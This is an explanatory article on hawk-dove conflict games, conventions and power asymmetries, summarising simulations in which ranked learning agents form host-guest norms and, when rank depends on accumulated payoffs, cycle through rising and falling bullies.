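# When power depends on past gains: feedback, cycles and norms in populations of AI agents

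## Conflict games, conventions and the meaning of power

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Conflict games model agents that want the same thing and can either fight for it or give way. Biologists used them to explain why animals so often settle disputes without injury, and economists and philosophers have since applied them to property and social norms. They can also describe a population of AI agents, meaning programs with different owners that meet repeatedly and compete for customers, contracts or computing time.

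In most conflicts one side has more *power*, meaning a greater ability to win or to take a larger share. An agent's *payoff* is what it gains from one interaction. A more powerful AI system wins more, almost by definition, but whether winning also makes it more powerful is a separate question. So is whether a population of such systems can ever reach a stable state. Studying either question requires a model that represents payoffs, behaviour and power separately. The usual starting point is a game with two strategies and four payoffs.

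### The hawk-dove game

Two agents meet over a resource, and each chooses how to act without knowing the other's choice. A *hawk* fights for the resource. A *dove* gives way to a hawk and shares with another dove. John Maynard Smith and George Price analysed this game in 1973 (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Evolutionary Game Theory*, 2002). The payoffs below come from a later version that Foley, Smead and colleagues used in *Avoiding the Bullies* (2021) to study dominance among unequal agents.

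| Payoff to an agent that plays | against a hawk | against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| hawk | 0 | 1 |
| dove | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Each agent does better if the other is a dove, whatever it plays itself. A fight is the worst outcome. Giving way still pays 0.4, so even an agent that always yields keeps accumulating something. (In the 1973 version a dove that yields gets nothing, and a fight costs more on average than it brings in.)

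A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices in which no agent can gain by changing only its own choice. One hawk facing one dove is such an equilibrium, and so is the reverse. But two agents with nothing to tell them apart cannot work out which of them should be the hawk. That leaves them the *mixed equilibrium*, in which hawks and doves occur in proportions that give both strategies the same average payoff.

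Suppose a fraction *p* of the population plays hawk and agents meet at random. A hawk earns 1 from each dove and nothing from each hawk, so its average payoff is 1 − *p*. A dove earns 0.4 from each hawk and 0.6 from each dove, so its average payoff is 0.4*p* + 0.6(1 − *p*) = 0.6 − 0.2*p*. The two averages are equal when *p* = 0.5. Everyone then averages 0.5, whether half the agents are permanent hawks or every agent tosses a coin to choose between hawk and dove.

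This is a poor result because a quarter of all meetings are fights in which neither side gets anything. In another quarter, two doves meet and get 0.6 each. In the remaining half, a hawk meets a dove, and the hawk gets 1 while the dove gets 0.4. A population of only doves would average 0.6, but it could not last, because a single hawk among them would get 1 at every meeting.

### How behaviour adjusts

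An equilibrium is a resting point, and a separate rule has to describe how agents get there. For large populations the standard rule is the *replicator equation*, which Novak, Chatterjee and Nowak (2013), in *Density games*, give in a form that for hawks reads:

d*p*/d*t* = *p* (*H* − *A*)

Here *p* is again the share of hawks, *H* is a hawk's average payoff and *A* is the average payoff of the whole population. A strategy spreads when it earns more than the average and declines when it earns less, at a speed that depends on the size of the gap. With 20% hawks, a hawk earns 0.8 against a population average of about 0.61, so hawks spread. With 80% hawks, a hawk earns 0.2 against an average of about 0.25, so their share falls. In both cases the share of hawks moves towards one half.

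The equation began as a description of animals that breed at different rates. Individual agents can also adjust by trial and error, which is called *reinforcement learning*. *Learning in Extensive-Form Games* (Roth and Erev, 1995) proposes a version in which an agent keeps a weight for each strategy and picks a strategy with a probability proportional to its weight. The agent then adds the payoff it received to the weight of the strategy it used. An agent that starts with a weight of 1 on hawk and 1 on dove plays hawk half the time. If it plays hawk and meets a dove, the hawk weight rises to 2 and the chance of playing hawk next time rises to two thirds. If it meets another hawk, it adds nothing and the odds stay the same. The agent doesn't need to know anyone else's payoffs. Foley and colleagues use this rule, but they reduce old weights by 1% each round and have agents sometimes choose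 at random.

The rule is crude, but it describes people fairly well. Erev and Roth (1998), in *Predicting How People Play Games*, gathered all the experiments they could find in which subjects played a game with a single, mixed equilibrium for at least a hundred rounds. Even a version of the rule with one adjustable parameter predicted play better than the equilibrium did. These experiments don't show how closely an AI agent that can reason about its opponent would follow the rule.

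The replicator equation, which comes from biology, can also describe the training of programs by reinforcement, at least approximately. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) sets out a theorem about a related rule, under which each payoff shifts the probabilities directly. As the learning steps become very small, agents that follow this rule trace the path of the replicator equation over any fixed stretch of time.

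How players behave before they reach equilibrium can matter more than the equilibrium itself. Roth and Erev simulated a bargaining game in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. The players stayed far from the predicted equilibrium for a very long time, even in a version of the model where they eventually began to approach it.

### Two conventions

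Agents can avoid fights if something outside the game distinguishes them. In the models of Foley and colleagues, one agent, the visitor, seeks out another, the host, and these roles distinguish the two. Agents that can learn separate behaviours for hosting and visiting can follow a *convention*, a self-enforcing rule that assigns an action to each role so that the two avoid a fight.

The hawk-dove game has two conventions. Under the *ownership* convention ("bourgeois" in the literature), the host plays hawk and the visitor plays dove, so the host keeps the resource. Under the *host-guest* convention ("paradoxical" in the literature), the host plays dove and the visitor plays hawk, so the host yields the resource. In both cases the hawk gets 1 and the dove gets 0.4, for an average of 0.7. This is higher than the 0.5 of the mixed equilibrium and the 0.6 of an all-dove population. But an individual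 agent averages 0.7 per meeting only if it hosts as often as it visits.

Neither rule needs an outside authority to enforce it, because an agent that breaks it alone loses 0.4. Under the ownership convention, a visitor that faces a hawk earns 0.4 by yielding and 0 by fighting, while its host faces a dove and earns 1 by playing hawk and 0.6 by sharing. The payoffs are the same under the host-guest convention, with the roles swapped. Game theorists call such an arrangement a *correlated equilibrium* because the agents tie their choices to a signal that both can see, as drivers do at a traffic light.

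A convention can also spread from a small beginning, such as a few agents following the ownership rule in a population of coin-tossers. Any choice against a coin-tosser earns 0.5 on average, so these agents lose nothing by following the rule. When two of them meet, they average 0.7. They therefore do slightly better than the coin-tossers, and their share grows. Maynard Smith called a strategy *evolutionarily stable* if a population that uses it can resist a small group that tries something different. Coin-tossing is stable in this sense in the plain game, but not once agents can see who is host and who is visitor.

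The payoffs don't favour either convention. In *Conflict and Convention in Dynamic Networks*, Foley, Forber and colleagues (2018) simulated learners that met at random, and the runs split evenly between the two conventions. When learners could choose whom to visit (*partner choice*), most runs settled on the host-guest rule.

Animals, however, commonly respect ownership and rarely follow the reverse convention, in which the owner gives way. Mesterton-Gibbons, Karabiyik and Sherratt (2014), in *The Iterated Hawk–Dove Game Revisited*, take this as a sign that the classical model lacks important biological detail. The missing detail may be uncertainty about who the owner is. Learners may also respond to small differences in a territory's value or its holder's fighting ability, an idea that Foley and colleagues (2018) took up from earlier work. If they do, some apparently pure conventions among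 animals rest on power. All human legal systems link possession to property, and Fabbri, Rizzolli and Maruotti (2020), in *Possession is Nine-Tenths of the Law*, use the hawk-dove game to explain how this link could arise without a lawmaker.

Philosophers have argued over whether such rules are conventions. David Lewis, whose 1969 book shaped the modern discussion, required that everyone who follows a convention want the others to follow it. The ownership rule fails this requirement because a visitor that yields would get 0.6 instead of 0.4 if the host broke the rule and shared. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) describes how Robert Sugden and others responded by dropping the requirement, and game theorists who study conflict generally use "convention" in this looser sense.

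A *norm*, the wider category, is a pattern of behaviour that most of a population follows and expects. Lewis thought that conventions tend to become norms, because people reproach or distrust those who break them. Margaret Gilbert objected that rational agents could keep to a convention without treating it as binding or enforcing it. The simulated agents of Foley and colleagues are close to her case, since they cannot reproach each other and have no idea that anyone ought to do anything. Whatever they "expect" of each other is contained in their learned weights, and they keep to the rule only because of the payoffs.

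### Power that is given and power that is won

In the game so far, both agents are equally strong and each gets 0 from a fight. Foley and colleagues add power by changing only that payoff. Every agent has a rank, and when two hawks meet, the higher-ranked one takes a prize while the other gets nothing. Only the order of the ranks matters, so even a narrow lead wins the whole prize.

The researchers then determine rank in two ways. In one version, they assign ranks at random at the start and never change them. This is *exogenous* power, which is set from outside the model and doesn't depend on what an agent wins or loses. In the other version, they recalculate ranks every 1,000 rounds from each agent's accumulated payoffs. This is *endogenous* power. Most earlier models of repeated conflict assumed that power was exogenous. Biologists face a similar choice when they explain dominance among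 animals, where rank may reflect existing differences between individuals or the effects of earlier wins and losses.

An AI agent would have exogenous power if its owner gave it a better model than its rivals had and let it keep that model regardless of results. It would have endogenous power if its earnings paid for more computing time, which helped it win the next contract. A real advantage could easily combine both. Because power is relative, an agent can gain steadily and still lose power if its rivals gain faster.

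Past payoffs shape the future under both learning and endogenous power, but learning changes what an agent does, while endogenous power changes the payoffs themselves. An agent that learns from winning as a hawk will play hawk more often, but the payoffs in its next fight are the same as in the last. With endogenous power, the same two hawks can meet twice and a different one can win the prize the second time. More aggressive play after a run of wins is therefore not enough to show that a system has become stronger.

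### What it means to settle down

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on conventions defines a state as stable if a system that enters it never leaves and a system that comes close enough stays close. For a population of unequal agents, we must also specify whether the state concerns rank, behaviour or norms. An agent's rank is stable if the agent keeps its place in the order. Its behaviour is stable if its chances of playing hawk as host and as visitor stop changing. The population's norm is stable if most agents keep following the same rule, regardless of which agents rank highest.

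None of these kinds of stability guarantees the others. When Foley and colleagues let rank depend on accumulated payoffs and let agents choose their partners, the host-guest convention lasted while every agent moved up and down the order. When ranks were permanently fixed and agents met at random, the convention could collapse. Either population could therefore be called stable or unstable, depending on whether "stable" refers to the ranks or the convention.

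Averages can mislead in the same way. Garrido-Merchán runs two learners against each other at rock-paper-scissors, where the equilibrium is to play each move a third of the time. One starts with a 40% chance of playing rock, which falls to 13.8% after 2,000 steps. Both learners are moving further from the equilibrium by then, but their average play over time still converges to it. In other games, behaviour can *cycle*, rising and falling repeatedly without settling, while an agent's recorded returns stay flat.

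Stability also depends on how a payoff affects the agent that receives it. In the replicator equation, a higher payoff makes a strategy spread faster. Novak and colleagues assumed instead that it raises the number of individuals the strategy can sustain in crowded conditions. If hawks and doves multiply at the same basic rate, they still coexist in a steady balance. If their rates differ, a mixture of two strategies that would always be stable under the replicator equation can become unstable, and the population then cycles indefinitely.

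## What happens when one agent is permanently stronger

The simplest way to add power to the hawk-dove game is to give each agent a permanent rank. Foley and colleagues do this in two of their models, assigning the ranks at random. They call the payoff to the higher-ranked of two hawks *f* and vary it from 0, where rank gives no advantage, to 1, where winning a fight yields as much as taking the resource from a dove. The other payoffs stay the same.

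### When fighting pays

The top-ranked agent wins every fight. Against a dove, it should play hawk, as any agent should, because that earns 1 rather than 0.6. Against a hawk, it gets *f* by fighting and 0.4 by yielding. If *f* is below 0.4, it does better to yield, even though it would win the fight. If *f* is above 0.4, hawk is its best reply to both hawks and doves, which makes hawk a *dominant strategy*. A convention can then no longer restrain this agent, because conventions work only if fighting in the wrong role leaves an agent worse off. Foley and colleagues call an agent that can ignore the convention a *bully*.

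The threshold equals the payoff for giving way and doesn't depend on population size or any other payoff. If that payoff were zero, as in the 1973 version of the game, any positive *f* would produce a bully.

Lower-ranked agents win only some of their fights. In a population of *N* agents, the agent at rank *i* outranks a randomly chosen partner with probability

*R* = 1 − (*i* − 1)/(*N* − 1)

If all of an agent's partners play hawk, the agent averages *R* × *f* by fighting and 0.4 by yielding. Hawk is therefore its dominant strategy when *R* × *f* is greater than 0.4. With 20 agents, the second-ranked agent outranks 18 of the other 19, so it needs an *f* of just over 0.42. Hawk is dominant for the top four agents at *f* = 0.5, the top seven at 0.6 and the top twelve at 1. Foley and colleagues calculate that it becomes dominant for half the population at *f* = 0.76.

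### Random meeting

Each simulation has 20 agents and runs for a million rounds, and the results are averages over 200 runs for each setting. In the first model, every agent visits a randomly chosen host in each round. Agents can't see each other's ranks and have to learn from their payoffs whether fighting is worthwhile.

Below the threshold, rank made no difference. The whole population settled on one convention, and the runs split evenly between ownership and host-guest. At the threshold, the top-ranked agent began to play hawk both as host and as visitor. More agents did the same as *f* rose, but the others kept to their convention. In many runs, even the weakest agent could still play hawk successfully as a visitor, because middle-ranked hosts had learned to yield after repeated losses to strong visitors. An agent in this model has only one set of weights for hosting, so it treats all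 visitors alike.

Near *f* = 0.7 the convention collapsed. The top half of the population played hawk in both roles and the bottom half played dove in both. The split falls near the middle because a weak agent does better visiting as a dove once just over half of its possible hosts are bullies, meaning agents that play hawk in both roles. If 10 of its 19 possible hosts are bullies and the other nine are doves, a weak agent that visits as a hawk gets 1 from each dove and nothing from the bullies, for an average of 0.47. If it visits as a dove, it averages 0.49. With one bully fewer, hawk would still be the better choice, by 0.53 to 0.51. The convention collapsed at a slightly lower *f* in the simulations than the calculated 0.76, and the researchers note that the way agents learn can matter close to the threshold.

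Bullies reduced the population's total payoff. Foley and colleagues found that when agents met at random, 31% of interactions were fights between hawks. A fight produces a total payoff of only *f*, compared with 1.4 for a meeting that follows a convention. Total payoffs were lowest at *f* = 0.5 and recovered slightly as *f* increased further, because the winner of each fight took more. Inequality was greatest at high values of *f*.

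### Partner choice

In the second model, agents choose whom to visit but can't refuse visitors. Each agent keeps a weight for every other agent and, after a visit, adds what it earned to the host's weight. A lost fight adds nothing, so agents gradually stop visiting hosts that beat them.

The first bully still appeared at *f* = 0.4, but there was no collapse. Most agents followed the host-guest convention at every value of *f*. Pure hawks, meaning agents at least 80% likely to play hawk in each role, peaked at about 20% of the population. This peak was at *f* = 0.7, where the population in the random-meeting model had split in half.

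Partner choice has this effect because it changes who visits a host. Agents learn to visit those they outrank, so most of a middle-ranked host's visitors are stronger than it is. That host does better to yield, even if it could beat many of the agents that now stay away. This also explains why pure hawks became rarer again at very high *f*, falling to about 15% at 0.9. When *f* is close to 1, the top agent earns almost as much from beating a hawk as from visiting a dove, so it stops choosing between hosts. The second- and third-ranked agents then receive more visits from an agent they can't beat, and they learn to yield at home.

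Above the threshold, the population always settled on the host-guest rule and never on ownership. The ownership rule would require all the weaker agents to yield when they visit. But every agent except the lowest-ranked can find a weaker host and beat it, so visitors learn to play hawk. Foley and colleagues had earlier found that, among agents of equal strength, partner choice often led to the host-guest rule even when the payoffs favoured ownership. Unequal power rules out ownership entirely, so the researchers leave open whether the host-guest rule still counts as a convention. Some definitions require that the population could have settled on a different rule.

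Even when agents changed their visiting habits much more slowly than their behaviour, about 98% of interactions at *f* = 0.7 followed the host-guest pattern.

It also reversed the link between rank and income. At *f* = 0.6, the lowest-ranked agent earned the most, and income fell with each step up in rank. Under the host-guest rule, an agent earns 1 from its own visit in each round and 0.4 from every visitor it receives. A bully without visitors therefore earns 1 per round, while a weak agent with three visitors earns 2.2. The isolated bully can still visit others and take the resource, but its hosts lose nothing extra because every other visitor also plays hawk.

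Bullies in this model end up isolated partly because they learn so simply. A bully gets 0.6 instead of 0.4 each time it fights off a visitor, and its learning rule reinforces that choice without accounting for visitors who never return. An agent that planned ahead could see that yielding at home brings in more over time, and might behave differently.

### Whether a hierarchy forms

The paper's abstract appears to contradict its results for this model. According to the abstract, "the competitive hierarchy never forms" under partner choice. But the results section describes a hierarchy in which the top agent visits anyone and receives almost no visitors, each agent further down has fewer hosts it can beat, and everyone visits the agent at the bottom.

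The results are more reliable than the abstract here because they describe what the simulated agents did. The abstract makes sense if "hierarchy" means the division into a hawk class and a dove class that appeared when agents met at random. That division does not form when agents can choose their hosts. The agents are still ranked by strength, and the ranking determines who visits whom, but the strongest agents no longer earn the most.

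The bully also keeps its rank despite its low income, because income doesn't affect strength in this model. If the other agents could no longer avoid it, it would be as dangerous as before. Isolation can lower a bully's rank only when rank depends on accumulated payoffs.

### Power and reciprocity

Partner choice and reciprocity between partners who meet repeatedly can both sustain cooperation among unequal agents, but a fixed difference in power does more damage to reciprocity. *Power asymmetry destabilizes reciprocal cooperation in social dilemmas* (Colnaghi, Santos and colleagues, 2025) studies this first in a version of the *prisoner's dilemma*. Each of two agents can give the other a benefit at a cost *c* to itself. Both gain if both give, but each is tempted to take the benefit and give nothing.

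In their model, power is the ability to affect a partner's payoff. When it cooperates, a strong agent gives its partner (1 + α)*b* and a weak one gives (1 − α)*b*, at the same cost, where *b* is the benefit between equals and α measures the difference in power. This is almost the opposite of power in the hawk-dove model, since the strong agent gets the smaller benefit when both cooperate. After each round, the same pair meets again with probability *w*. Each agent either always defects or plays *tit-for-tat*, cooperating first and then copying its partner's last move.

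A strong agent that cooperates with a tit-for-tat partner earns (1 − α)*b* − *c* in each round, over an average of 1/(1 − *w*) rounds. If it defects, it gets (1 − α)*b* once and nothing afterwards. Cooperation is the better choice when

*w* > *c* / ((1 − α)*b*)

With a benefit of 1 and a cost of 0.4, equal partners can sustain cooperation if the chance of meeting again is above 40%. If α is 0.5, the strong agent gets 0.5 for each 0.4 it gives up, and the required chance rises to 80%. At α = 0.6 it only breaks even, so no amount of repetition can sustain cooperation. The weak agent would still benefit from continuing in all these cases, but its partner has too little to gain. Even where cooperation is stable, universal defection is also stable, and a few cooperators can't easily change it.

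Colnaghi and colleagues then study the *snowdrift game*, in which two drivers are stuck and either can clear the road. Its payoffs are ranked in the same order as in hawk-dove. The driver who waits is the hawk and the one who shovels is the dove. With fixed power, full cooperation requires the same minimum *w* as before.

When power varied, each agent was equally likely to be the strong or the weak one in an unequal pair. In the snowdrift game, selection then favoured a strategy that reciprocates with equals and stronger partners but defects against weaker ones, as long as the chance of meeting again was not too high. Unlike a permanently weak agent, an agent that does the work while weak can then expect to benefit when it is strong. In the prisoner's dilemma, strategies that depended on relative power almost never did better than treating everyone alike. Average cooperation fell in both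 games as the power difference grew, and *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) reports a similar decline among language-model agents under a fixed leader.

These results are less favourable than those for the host-guest convention, partly because the weak agents have fewer options. They can't look for another partner and can respond to a defector only by defecting, which in the snowdrift game leaves both drivers stuck. A dove in the hawk-dove model can keep yielding and collect 0.4 each time.

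The two studies also measure success differently. If the weak driver shovels while the strong one waits, Colnaghi and colleagues count a failure to cooperate, whereas Foley and colleagues would count the equivalent outcome as an avoided conflict. A population that is peaceful by the second standard can therefore be exploitative by the first.

Other work on reciprocity agrees that inequality is usually a problem for cooperation. *Social dilemmas among unequals*, by Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues, starts from the observation that direct reciprocity requires sufficiently equal partners. Colnaghi and colleagues report its findings that extreme differences in what people have to contribute prevent cooperation, but that unequal resources can help when people also differ in how much their contributions produce. They also cite laboratory experiments on unequal prisoner's dilemmas in which players with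 less to gain from cooperation were more tempted to defect, as their own model predicts.

### Who gets to choose

The case for partner choice rests on proof as well as simulations. *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026) proves that partner choice promotes cooperation among learning agents under simple rules, but the result does not cover unequal power. When agents are unequal, it matters which of them can choose their partners.

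In the experiment reported in *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* (Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski, 2016), one student in each group played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with two others. In some groups this central player, but not the partners, could replace one of the other players every ten rounds. The researchers classed central players as extortioners if they cooperated clearly less than their partners while still making it worthwhile for those partners to cooperate. With the power to replace, 13 of 29 central players met this definition, compared with 1 of 17 without it. The threat of replacement raised cooperation, but much of the gain went to the central player. Extortioners averaged 27.1 cents per interaction and their partners 16.1, while both sides averaged 22.1 in the groups whose central player could replace partners but did not extort.

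Even when everyone can choose partners, the weak benefit only if they have a reason to avoid the strong. In *Partner choice and cooperation in social dilemmas can increase resource inequality* (Stallen, Snijder and colleagues, 2023), strength made people attractive partners. The 336 participants, in groups of eight, had permanently high or low resources to contribute to a shared fund, and their contributions had high or low productivity. Almost everyone at first wanted a partner who was high on both, but those participants mostly chose each other. The people who were low on both ended up together, usually against their wishes.

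Cooperation held up better when participants chose their partners than when the experimenters assigned them, but inequality was greater. The Gini index, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and rises towards 1 as inequality grows, was 0.44 with partner choice and 0.24 without it. With partner choice, the most advantaged quarter received 51.8% of the earnings instead of 33.6%, and the least advantaged quarter received 9.0% instead of 20.2%. Stallen and colleagues found no clear difference in total earnings.

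## What happens when strength depends on past gains

When ranks are fixed, a bully that nobody visits earns little but stays as strong as before. In their third model, Foley and colleagues instead rank agents by what they have earned, so an agent whose income falls can also lose power. The payoffs, the 20 agents and the freedom to choose a host are the same as in the fixed-rank model with partner choice.

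### The model step by step

A simulation runs for a million rounds, and each round has four steps:

1. Each agent uses its weights for the possible hosts to choose one other agent to visit.
2. The visitor and the host each choose hawk or dove. Every agent has one pair of weights for visiting and another for hosting.
3. Both collect their payoffs, including *f* for the higher-ranked of two hawks.
4. Every agent updates its weights.

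Every 1,000 rounds, the simulation also re-ranks the agents by their cumulative payoffs. Foley and colleagues chose this interval to smooth out the effects of random mistakes, and they report that ranking more or less often makes no substantial difference.

The rule for updating a weight is

*w*′ = (1 − δ)*w* + π

Here *w* is the old weight, *w*′ is the new one, and π is the payoff the agent has just received from that option. The discount rate δ is 0.01. For an option the agent didn't choose, π is zero, so the weight only shrinks. The same rule updates the weights for choosing hawk or dove and for choosing a host.

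Because agents discount past payoffs, a payoff loses half its influence after about 69 updates and 99% after about 460. An agent can therefore forget a host almost completely between one ranking and the next.

Agents also occasionally make mistakes by choosing at random. Foley and colleagues set the rate of these random choices at 1% in most of their 2018 simulations of equally strong agents. Mistakes are important when ranks change because the learning rule doesn't directly use rank, so an agent finds out that it has become strong only by fighting and winning.

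### One agent's rise and fall

The lowest-ranked agent loses every fight, so it has learned to yield at home, and a visitor that plays hawk gets 1 from it. It is also the safest host, because every visitor outranks it and would win if the host fought back by mistake. This makes it popular with visitors, and its popularity reinforces itself. In the 2018 study, agents visited a host more often once it began to favour dove, and they learned to play hawk there, which gave the host more reason to yield.

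This agent earns more because it has more visitors. With three visitors it earns 2.2 per round, while the average agent, with one, earns 1.4. Over the 1,000 rounds before the next ranking, it earns 800 more than the average agent, so its rank rises.

At first the agent keeps yielding at home out of habit, although it could now beat most of its visitors. Then it plays hawk by mistake and wins *f* instead of 0.4. If *f* is above 0.4, the win reinforces hawk more than yielding would have reinforced dove. The agent fights more often, wins again and becomes a bully.

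Once a host switches to aggression, its visitors get nothing, and their weights for this host shrink by 1% per round, so they visit other hosts more and more. Foley and colleagues find that the number of visitors drops sharply soon after the switch, and that the host's rank then declines more steadily. The visitors don't coordinate or intend any punishment. In the usual evolutionary account of how human groups controlled bullies, by contrast, members band together to punish, exile or kill them.

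Without visitors, the bully still earns about 1 per round by visiting others, but this is 0.4 below average, so it falls another 400 behind in every ranking period. Eventually it no longer outranks the few visitors that still arrive. Fighting them brings nothing and yielding brings 0.4, so it learns to yield again. Mistakes help here too, because if visitors choose a host at random 1% of the time, even a host that everyone avoids receives about one visitor every 100 rounds. These visitors discover that the former bully has become a dove and begin to return.

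Not every agent swings from one extreme to the other. According to a supplement to the paper, only an agent at the very bottom collects enough to climb all the way to the top. An agent that falls almost to the bottom usually rises only part of the way, and some agents spend most of their time moving between middle ranks.

### Speed, cost and equality

Cycles begin at *f* = 0.4, which is also where the first bully appears in the fixed-rank models. Below this threshold, no agent gains by fighting, and ranks don't change. Cycles become shorter as *f* increases past 0.4.

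The update rule shows why. A host that has yielded to one visitor per round for a long time has a dove weight of about 40. At that level, the 0.4 it earns each round replaces the 1% that it forgets. Suppose its hawk weight *h* is still small, so that it plays hawk with a probability of about *h*/40. If it outranks its visitors, it adds an average of *hf*/40 to the hawk weight per round, while forgetting removes *h*/100. The hawk weight therefore grows each round by a fraction of

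(*f* − 0.4)/40

This growth is 0.5% at *f* = 0.6 and 1.5% at *f* = 1, so aggression takes hold three times as fast at *f* = 1, where winning a fight is worth as much as taking the resource from a dove. The agent then loses its visitors and begins to fall sooner. Just above the threshold, growth is close to zero and a strong agent can go on yielding for a long time.

About 11% of interactions in the changing-rank model are fights between hawks, compared with 31% when ranks are fixed and agents meet at random. With fixed ranks and partner choice, fights almost disappear once agents have learned whom to avoid, because the same agents remain dangerous. When ranks change, agents have to keep relearning whom to avoid by losing to each new bully.

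Fights reduce the population's average payoff modestly. At *f* = 0.6, if 11% of meetings are fights and the rest follow the host-guest rule, the average total payoff per meeting is 1.31 instead of 1.4, about 6% less.

In return, lasting inequality disappears. The supplement shows a run at *f* = 0.8 in which every agent spends close to 5% of the time in each of the 20 ranks, which is what an equal split would give. The abstract describes long-term inequality as "completely eliminated". The supplement's claim that agents earn similar payoffs whatever their initial rank is safer, since some agents mostly stay in the middle ranks. Those agents need not end up poorer, because an agent that never becomes very popular or very isolated also earns close to the average.

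This equality holds only over time. At any moment some agents are popular and others are isolated, and in an ordinary meeting one side still gets 1 and the other 0.4. *Evolution of equal division among unequal partners* (2014) presents a model in which partner choice instead leads strong and weak partners to share the benefits of cooperation equally, whatever the balance of power between them. In the changing-rank model, no agent develops a preference for fair shares, and agents do about equally well because none of them keeps a top rank.

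### The norm outlasts its violators

Each agent's rank, visitors and behaviour as a host never stop changing, yet most of the population follows the host-guest norm throughout.

Much of this stability comes from how visitors behave. Agents of every rank play hawk on close to 100% of their visits, so the cycle affects only what they do at home. A host facing an aggressive visitor does best to yield unless it expects to win, and only a few agents near the top can expect that at any one time. When one of them falls, it returns to the norm and another agent starts breaking it, so violators remain a minority.

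The host-guest norm also tolerates constant changes in who visits whom. On a web page about the 2018 study, Foley and colleagues explain that a population can reach this norm through many patterns of visits, but typically reaches the ownership norm only if visits stay evenly spread across hosts. A population with changing ranks keeps producing popular and isolated hosts, so it is less likely to reach the ownership norm but can still reach the host-guest norm.

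### Why partner choice and changing ranks are both necessary

Foley and colleagues compare all four combinations of random or chosen partners with fixed or changing ranks. The results below are for *f* = 0.6.

| | Fixed ranks | Ranks based on past payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Random meeting | Top-ranked agents earn the most | Top-ranked agents earn the most, and ranks never change |
| Partner choice | Low-ranked agents earn the most but stay weak | Ranks cycle, and all agents earn similar amounts over time |

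Under random meeting, ranks could change but don't, because a bully receives as many visitors as anyone else. At *f* = 0.6, fighting is the best choice for the top seven agents whatever others do. If the other 13 follow the host-guest rule, the top agent averages 0.87 on its visits, because it gets 0.6 from each of the six other bullies and 1 from each of the 13 doves. It also gets 0.6 from its average of one visitor per round, for a total of 1.47. An agent that follows the rule averages only 0.63 on its visits, because it gets nothing from the seven bullies, and 0.4 at home, for a total of 1.03. The ranking therefore stays the same each time it is updated.

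With partner choice, the bully loses the 0.6 it earned at home. But it has to change its behaviour only when lower income also reduces its strength.

Changes in power are not enough to make a population cycle. *Power Allocation Games on Signed Networks* (2025) models countries linked as allies or enemies, whose power changes according to how safe they are, and proves that the system converges to an equilibrium with probability one.

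### Wealth or recent income

Ranking agents by "cumulative payoffs" could mean counting everything they have ever earned or mainly what they earned recently. Foley and colleagues say rank depends on total cumulative payoffs, and neither the paper nor its supplement gives a formula for discounting those totals. The 1% discount rate appears only in the learning rules.

The totals also seem to be discounted. If two hawks have identical cumulative payoffs, the simulation gives each *f*/3, but the researchers say such ties are extremely rare "given discounting". This makes sense if older payoffs shrink over time, because agents that earned the same amounts in a different order would then have different totals.

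The discount rate strongly affects how long a bully can keep its rank. If the simulation discounted totals by 1% per round, a payoff would keep only 0.004% of its value after 1,000 rounds. Rank would then depend almost entirely on the last few hundred rounds, and a bully that lost its visitors could fall at the next ranking. Without discounting, its past wealth would protect it for longer. If a bully led the average agent by 10,000 and that lead shrank by 0.4 per round, the bully would stay ahead for 25,000 rounds.

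Cycles are possible in both versions, because rank depends on differences between agents and an isolated bully always falls behind. But strength based on recent income is like the position of a company that must pay for this month's operations out of this month's sales, while strength based on lifetime earnings is like that of a company with large reserves. Foley and colleagues have published their replication code, which should show which version they used.

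### What the cycle depends on

Strength cannot compound in this model, because an agent one unit ahead of a rival wins the same *f* as an agent 10,000 units ahead, and *f* stays the same throughout the simulation. A prize that grew with the winner's lead might not save an isolated bully, since hardly anyone visits it to fight. Its wealth would also have to bring visitors back or increase what it takes from doves. Wealth can attract partners, as it did in the experiment by Stallen and colleagues. The models with lasting winners in the next section let advantages compound.

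The climb back to power depends on the 0.4 payoff for yielding. In their supplement, the researchers test this by subtracting a constant from every payoff when they calculate ranks, while leaving the learning rule unchanged. When the constant is 0.4, yielding adds nothing to an agent's rank, losing a fight lowers it, and the cycles disappear. A popular host with three visitors then gets 0.6 from its own visit and nothing from the visitors, the same total as an isolated bully. Popularity no longer brings power, and ranks change mostly at random.

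The original hawk-dove game of 1973 has payoffs of this kind, so the cycle is not a general property of hawk-dove games with changing ranks. It requires agents to profit from being exploited. The host-guest norm was more robust and still emerged in these simulations, although some top-ranked agents kept switching between hawk and dove at home.

Each agent must also visit someone in every round, and no host can refuse a visitor. These rules guarantee the isolated bully an income of about 1, so isolation weakens it without ruining it. They also guarantee that agents who yield have someone to yield to. Since payoffs are never negative, no agent would gain by skipping a meeting. If payoffs could be negative, the weakest agents might prefer to withdraw, and a declining bully might find few hosts.

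A bully also can't force others to visit it. Foley and colleagues acknowledge that they assume bullies can't put up obstacles that change the interactions or the payoffs. A bully that could punish its visitors for leaving, or cut them off from other hosts, might keep both its income and its rank, and so might a supplier whose customers have nowhere else to go. The results for random meeting are a better guide to such cases, because there a bully keeps its visitors however it treats them.

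Letting only the visitor choose also affects the outcome. When Foley and colleagues let both sides adjust their ties in the 2018 model, equally strong agents tended to settle into a different pattern, in which one agent became a permanent dove and all the others learned to play hawk and visit only that agent. This avoids fights without any convention about hosts and visitors. The changing-rank simulations all use one-sided choice, so they don't show whether a permanent dove at the centre would grow strong enough to start playing hawk against its visitors.

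Finally, the agents have short memories and no foresight. An agent that has risen and fallen repeats the same mistake because it has forgotten the fall. A popular host that looked ahead could keep yielding, retain its visitors and stay at the top without ever using its strength. Ranks might then stop changing, and the population would have a lasting leader that behaved like everyone else. The model gives no reason to expect cycles among agents that can plan this way.

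### When cycles are too slow to see

The bully's fall depends on how quickly others learn to avoid it. *Strategic Origins of Network Structure* (2026) derives a formula for how fast partner choice concentrates when payoffs stay the same. The population starts from random meeting and goes through ℓ generations of learning. The probability that an agent then chooses a given type of partner is proportional to

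*x* × *U*^ℓ

where *x* is that type's share of the population and *U* is the payoff from meeting it. If two equally common types pay 1 and 0.5, the better type receives two thirds of the visits after one generation and 97% after five.

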